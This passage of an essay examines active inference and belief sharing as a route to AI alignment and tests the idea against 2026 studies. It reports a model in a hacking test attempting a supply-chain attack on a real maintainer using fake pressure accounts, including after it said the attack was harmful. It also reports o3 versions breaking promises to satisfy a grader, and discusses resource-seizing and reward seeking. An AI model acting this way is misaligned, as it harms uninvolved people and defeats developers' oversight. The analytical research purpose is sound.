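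The outcome depended on how many agents had a strong confirmation bias. When 15% did, more agents ended up with the new idea than with the old one, but when 85% did, the old idea kept its majority. Kastel and colleagues describe the less biased population as more open-minded. However, they deliberately gave the ideas no content, so the new idea was different but not better. The 2022 white paper relies on curiosity to make machines learn what people want, but here curiosity helped one agent that never listened to others win over many that did.

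These simulations all use only two to fifty agents, each with a model far simpler than a person's or a large AI system's. They show that belief sharing can fail in particular ways, but they cannot show how often it would fail among people and machines.

### How much agreement is desirable

Friston and colleagues warn that agents who take each other's perspective could still end up in an undesirable equilibrium. One example is "the elimination of a healthy diversity of perspectives", which they call a pathology of alignment. They contrast the network they want with an ant colony, where most individuals are replaceable copies. They think shared intelligence can emerge only among agents with different experiences, because each person knows something nobody else does.

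The two friends were right to raise their odds from 3:1 to 9:1 because they had touched different parts of the animal. If ten copies of one AI model gave the same answer, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than that of ten independent witnesses, because the copies all learned from the same data.

Friston and colleagues accept that belief sharing limits this diversity, since agents have to be predictable to one another, but they expect it to limit conformity too. The simulations give less reason for confidence, because a population could converge on one view or split into two camps, depending on the network and the agents' biases.

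*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) makes diversity part of the goal. It argues against relying on one-sided control, such as training AI models on human ratings of their answers, and proposes that people and machines adapt to each other. Agents would still pursue their own rewards, but an added term in their objective would push them to reduce a free energy defined for the whole group. The paper defines plurality as "a stable multimodal distribution of shared beliefs". A multimodal distribution has more than one peak, so the population would contain several lasting clusters of agents, each with its own worldview.

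But a polarised population also has several peaks. The polarisation measure used by Albarracin and colleagues would give a high score both to two hostile camps and to two communities that disagreed but kept learning from each other. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* relies on negotiation between worldviews to keep the clusters on good terms, with help from trust-building social mechanisms it calls "gardeners". It leaves the design of those mechanisms to future research. Lasting clusters also make more sense for some questions than for others. A household can live with several views on how tidy the floor should be, but if the sentinels form several clusters over where the predator is, at most one cluster can be right.

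## Whether shared models bring shared goals, and whether language can ground them

The sentinels and the predator may agree exactly on where the predator is but want opposite things to happen next. In the 2022 white paper, Ramstead and his co-authors wrote that shared goals emerge from shared narratives, but they did not give the steps in between, which another writer has tried to supply.

### Two copies and one battery

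Roman Leventov also reasons from active inference in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023). He thinks goals matter less than people suppose, because an active inference agent only compares plans. Its apparent goal is a predicted state of the world, which it can drop at the next step. He argues for aligning the generative model, which he divides into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (the world's current state). If people and machines agreed on all of these, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and goal alignment "will take care of itself".

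He also argues that shared goals require shared models. The meaning of a request to make people happy depends on what happiness is, how to tell whether people have it, and which ways of producing it are acceptable. A machine that answered those questions differently from its makers could follow the request and still do something they would hate.

A commenter called winstonne replied with a counterexample in which an agent is cloned and both copies are put where there are only enough resources for one. The copies are identical, but they have to compete. Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat".

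The copies have the same preference, "I survive", but "I" refers to a different agent in each. The same is true of preferences in the white paper, which scores outcomes by how likely they are to happen "to me". Suppose two identical robots need the only charged battery in the house. They draw lots for it, and the loser can accept the result or fight. Half of all fights wreck the battery, and in the rest each robot is equally likely to win. Fighting therefore gives the loser a 25% chance of getting the battery, and leaves a 50% chance that one of the two robots gets it. The table gives the loser's expected log preferences, and the loser chooses the option closer to zero.

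| What each robot prefers, with probability 0.99 | Accept | Fight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have the battery" | −4.61 | −3.46 | Fight |
| "One of us has the battery" | −0.01 | −2.31 | Accept |

The robots agree on every fact in both rows, including the odds in a fight. They avoid fighting only if their shared model includes a preference about both of them.

Leventov could answer that his methodology includes ethics, and that a shared ethics might require the loser to accept the outcome. This is probably the best defence of his view, but it makes it much less surprising. If the shared ethics ranks outcomes for everyone, the agents have agreed on goals from the start. The two copies can still fight if it covers only how to deliberate, even when they deliberate in the same way.

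The objection does not refute his converse claim. Agreement on goals may well be useless between agents who understand the words differently, and this is closer to what Ramstead and his co-authors claimed in 2025 about a common format.

Friston and colleagues seem aware that understanding others is not enough. Right after introducing sympathetic intelligence, they warn against equilibria like the predator-prey systems in nature. They don't elaborate, but they may mean that predators benefit from modelling their prey. A cat that takes a mouse's perspective well enough to predict which way it will run can catch it. Similarly, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI systems will rely on reinforcement learning and will treat people as a resource to exploit, "just like any other complex mechanism in their environment".

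### Where preferences about people could come from

Researchers close to Ramstead's work have proposed several ways to give a machine the right preferences about people. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose that the machine infer other agents' generative models, which contain those agents' preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. To illustrate this, they sketch Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics in mathematical form, describing an agent that acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others.

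Inferring someone's preferences is a separate step from acting to fulfil them, and a con artist can be good at the first without doing the second. In this proposal, the machine infers what people prefer, but its designer has to build in the aim of fulfilling those preferences. The proposal also weakens one reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, that active inference agents are not reinforcement learners, because Da Costa and colleagues point out that log probabilities can be read as reward functions. An agent whose preferences leave people out could therefore exploit them, whether its designer described those preferences as log probabilities or as rewards.

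winstonne would prefer machines not to rely on inferring values at all. A traffic controller that wanted a 5% improvement in traffic flow might bulldoze car-free neighbourhoods to get it. Winstonne would have it treat the residents' property rights as a boundary, which it could cross only after negotiating with them. It would not need to know why they like their streets. This seems easier than inferring what everyone wants, though somebody has to draw the boundaries, and a designer who forgot the vase could forget a boundary too.

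Jeff Beck, Ramstead's colleague at Noumenal Labs, returns to reward functions, but he argues against simply writing down an objective in Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026). He would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that explains people's behaviour, then alter that function slightly. Small alterations are appealing because a machine that starts from how people already behave is less likely to go badly wrong.

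But different rewards can explain the same behaviour. An owner who walks slowly past a vase may value it, or she may have a sore knee. Similarly, Beck says in the same interview that someone who sees only what a system does can't be certain whether it plans ahead or just follows a very sophisticated rule. He still thinks it is reasonable to adopt the simplest explanation, but the simplest explanation of the owner's walk could be wrong.

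Alex Kiefer, a co-author of the 2022 white paper, doubts that digital machines can have preferences in the full sense. Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that knowledge is easy to build, since any physical trace can store information for a system able to decode it. Desire is harder because it has to produce action from within. He argues that random fluctuations in the body help drive behaviour in living things, while a digital computer suppresses such fluctuations to keep its code intact. He thinks real motivation requires hardware whose physical dynamics are also its thinking, so that the software is lost with the machine, and that programming a digital agent to minimise free energy would not be enough.

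Kiefer expects agents without real motivation to game their objectives. He imagines a powerful text predictor that seizes resources so that all its inputs are easy to predict. He jokes in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." This is a real risk for Ramstead's approach, because an agent can make its observations probable by narrowing what it observes, unless its prior preferences rule that out.

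Kiefer finds his argument somewhat reassuring because he thinks systems without lifelike motivation are unlikely to become successful schemers. Events in 2026 make it less reassuring, because a digital model can do a lot of damage while pursuing a task, whether or not it desires anything.

### Models that knew an action was harmful

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. AISI (2026) reported that during one such test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It tried a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that others will install. The model submitted the code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

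Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, models work from written summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

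After about four added facts about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, and did so in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

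These results count against the idea that exchanging beliefs is enough for alignment. Mythos 5 and its testers shared a language, and its answers agreed with their view of the situation. A defender of Ramstead's view could reply that the model never really shared the testers' view. An active inference agent uses the same beliefs to answer questions and to plan, but nothing guarantees that a language model does. The reply is reasonable, and it supports the white paper's call for explicit beliefs that people can inspect. It also means that a machine's messages alone cannot show whether it shares a person's model.

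Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the facts. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so by Bayes' rule the file should barely have changed the odds. Every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that the model's drive to finish its task biased its beliefs.

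Designers of active inference agents have to guard against the same bias, because the framework treats what an agent wants as something the agent expects. Keeping preferences in a separate component, C, as standard models do, helps. But a designer would still have to make sure that an agent that wants the maintainer to be simulated does not treat that desire as evidence that he is.

Anthropic found two faults when it investigated separate incidents involving its models. The models showed bias in reasoning about evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Better shared generative models might correct the bias, but the replays give little reason to expect them to correct the recklessness, since Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had the facts.

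More conventional training may reduce such attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, but its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise the challenge as a test of alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

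### Models that side with the grader

Another experiment tested whose preferences a model follows when it knows that they conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to change what the models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during such training. They didn't want to do this by telling the models in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

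They therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

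| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend on 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks.

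Part of this result supports Ramstead's case against reward specification, because the late version of o3 behaved much like the white paper's reinforcement learner, whose one precise preference is for reward. The result also shows that a model can learn what its developers want and still give that little weight. The documents taught each copy both the developers' preferences and the grader's, and the late version mostly acted on the grader's.

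The experiment also creates a problem for learning preferences from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model serving its developers and a model serving its grader act identically whenever the same behaviour satisfies both, so an observer could not tell from those cases which kind of model it was. A machine that learned human preferences by watching people would face the same ambiguity about what they want.

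### Language as common ground

In 2025, Ramstead and his co-authors rejected words as the common format. Language models have since become agents that operate computers, run experiments and act on the results. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to find out whether it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once, it examined the site's security certificate, reasoned that a simulation could not have a genuine one, and concluded that the site was real. Another time, it decided that both GitHub and its certificate were fake.

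The second conclusion was correct, because the researchers' software was generating all the results. Ramstead's comparison of language models with prisoners watching shadows now fits less well, since this model could test its surroundings and argue about what lay behind them. The episode also shows how easily a text interface can fool such a model. A person using the same interface might have been fooled too, but could have phoned the maintainer to check.

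Written language also worked fairly well for helping investigators understand the models. Järviniemi and colleagues call the models' written reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident, although they could not verify that it was faithful. Other evidence shows that written reasoning is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about one.

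Bo Wen of IBM proposes expressing an AI agent's beliefs in language. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Wen keeps the usual components of an active inference model but writes them as sentences, with preferences listed separately from beliefs. People could read and correct each component. Wen arranges agents in layers, with human values in the outermost layer, and preferences pass down from there.

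Wen argues that in a complex environment, tables of numbers are no easier to read than a neural network's weights, which conflicts with the white paper's claim that explicit generative models are easy to audit. He also points out that a person can learn a card-sorting task from a brief explanation, while a monkey needs about a year of training. Language can convey a goal quickly to someone who already understands most of the situation, much as Ramstead's work on common ground suggests.

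Part of Wen's case is already out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that language models lacked persistent, goal-directed behaviour and that active inference would supply it. Models now pursue goals through long tasks without active inference, sometimes too persistently.

The AISI replays also come close to testing his main idea. Mythos 5's summary was a set of beliefs in plain English that the researchers could read and edit, as Wen recommends. Editing the facts did not stop the attacks, and editing the instructions stopped most of them. Wen's architecture has more checks than a single summary, such as comparing conclusions reached through different forms of the free energy equations. But if a language model carries out the plans, people also need to know that the sentences they read are the ones guiding the model.

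This suggests a better argument for Ramstead's explicit models than the claim that language is too limited. In a small active inference agent, an engineer can trace how a change in one probability alters the choice of plan, but she cannot yet do the same for a change to a sentence in a language model's summary. It is unknown whether she could still do it in an active inference agent large enough to run a household, and Wen's point about unreadable tables gives some reason to doubt it.

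### Whether everything that persists has a model

The 2025 argument for object-based models starts from the premise that whatever persists must model its surroundings. That premise depends on Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries around things. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticised this use of the idea in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets" (named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl), which are part of a scientist's statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world.

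A biologist who finds a Pearl blanket in her model of a cell has learned which variables she can ignore when predicting the others. To conclude that the cell's membrane is itself a blanket, or that the cell infers what lies outside it, she needs further assumptions about the cell that her model's mathematics does not contain.

Some critics have instead doubted that physical systems have Markov blankets at all. Replying to one of them, winstonne quotes Ramstead's summary of a mathematical result: as systems gain dimensions, "the probability of finding a Markov blanket between subsets approaches 1". If so, blankets are common, which makes them less useful for explaining human thought. A vase may have one, and so may half the vase plus some of the surrounding air. People see only the vase as an object, so something besides the blanket must explain why.

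Da Costa and colleagues call it "a tautology" that a system's most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a generative model of its world. This starting point is true of every system, so it cannot settle which model is the right one, and they treat that choice as an open problem.

Beck defends this way of modelling more modestly. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that "a lot of this stuff is as if", meaning that scientists should describe a system as a planner when that is the simplest way to predict its behaviour. This defence gives up the claim that everything literally infers its surroundings, but an engineer doesn't need that claim to build a robot.

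The case for object-based models would then depend on how well they work. Da Costa and colleagues point to AXIOM, an active inference system that models its world as objects and mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps, far more efficiently than deep reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that modeling objects helps a machine learn quickly. We can learn little about alignment from it, since the games contain no people whose wishes the system has to learn.
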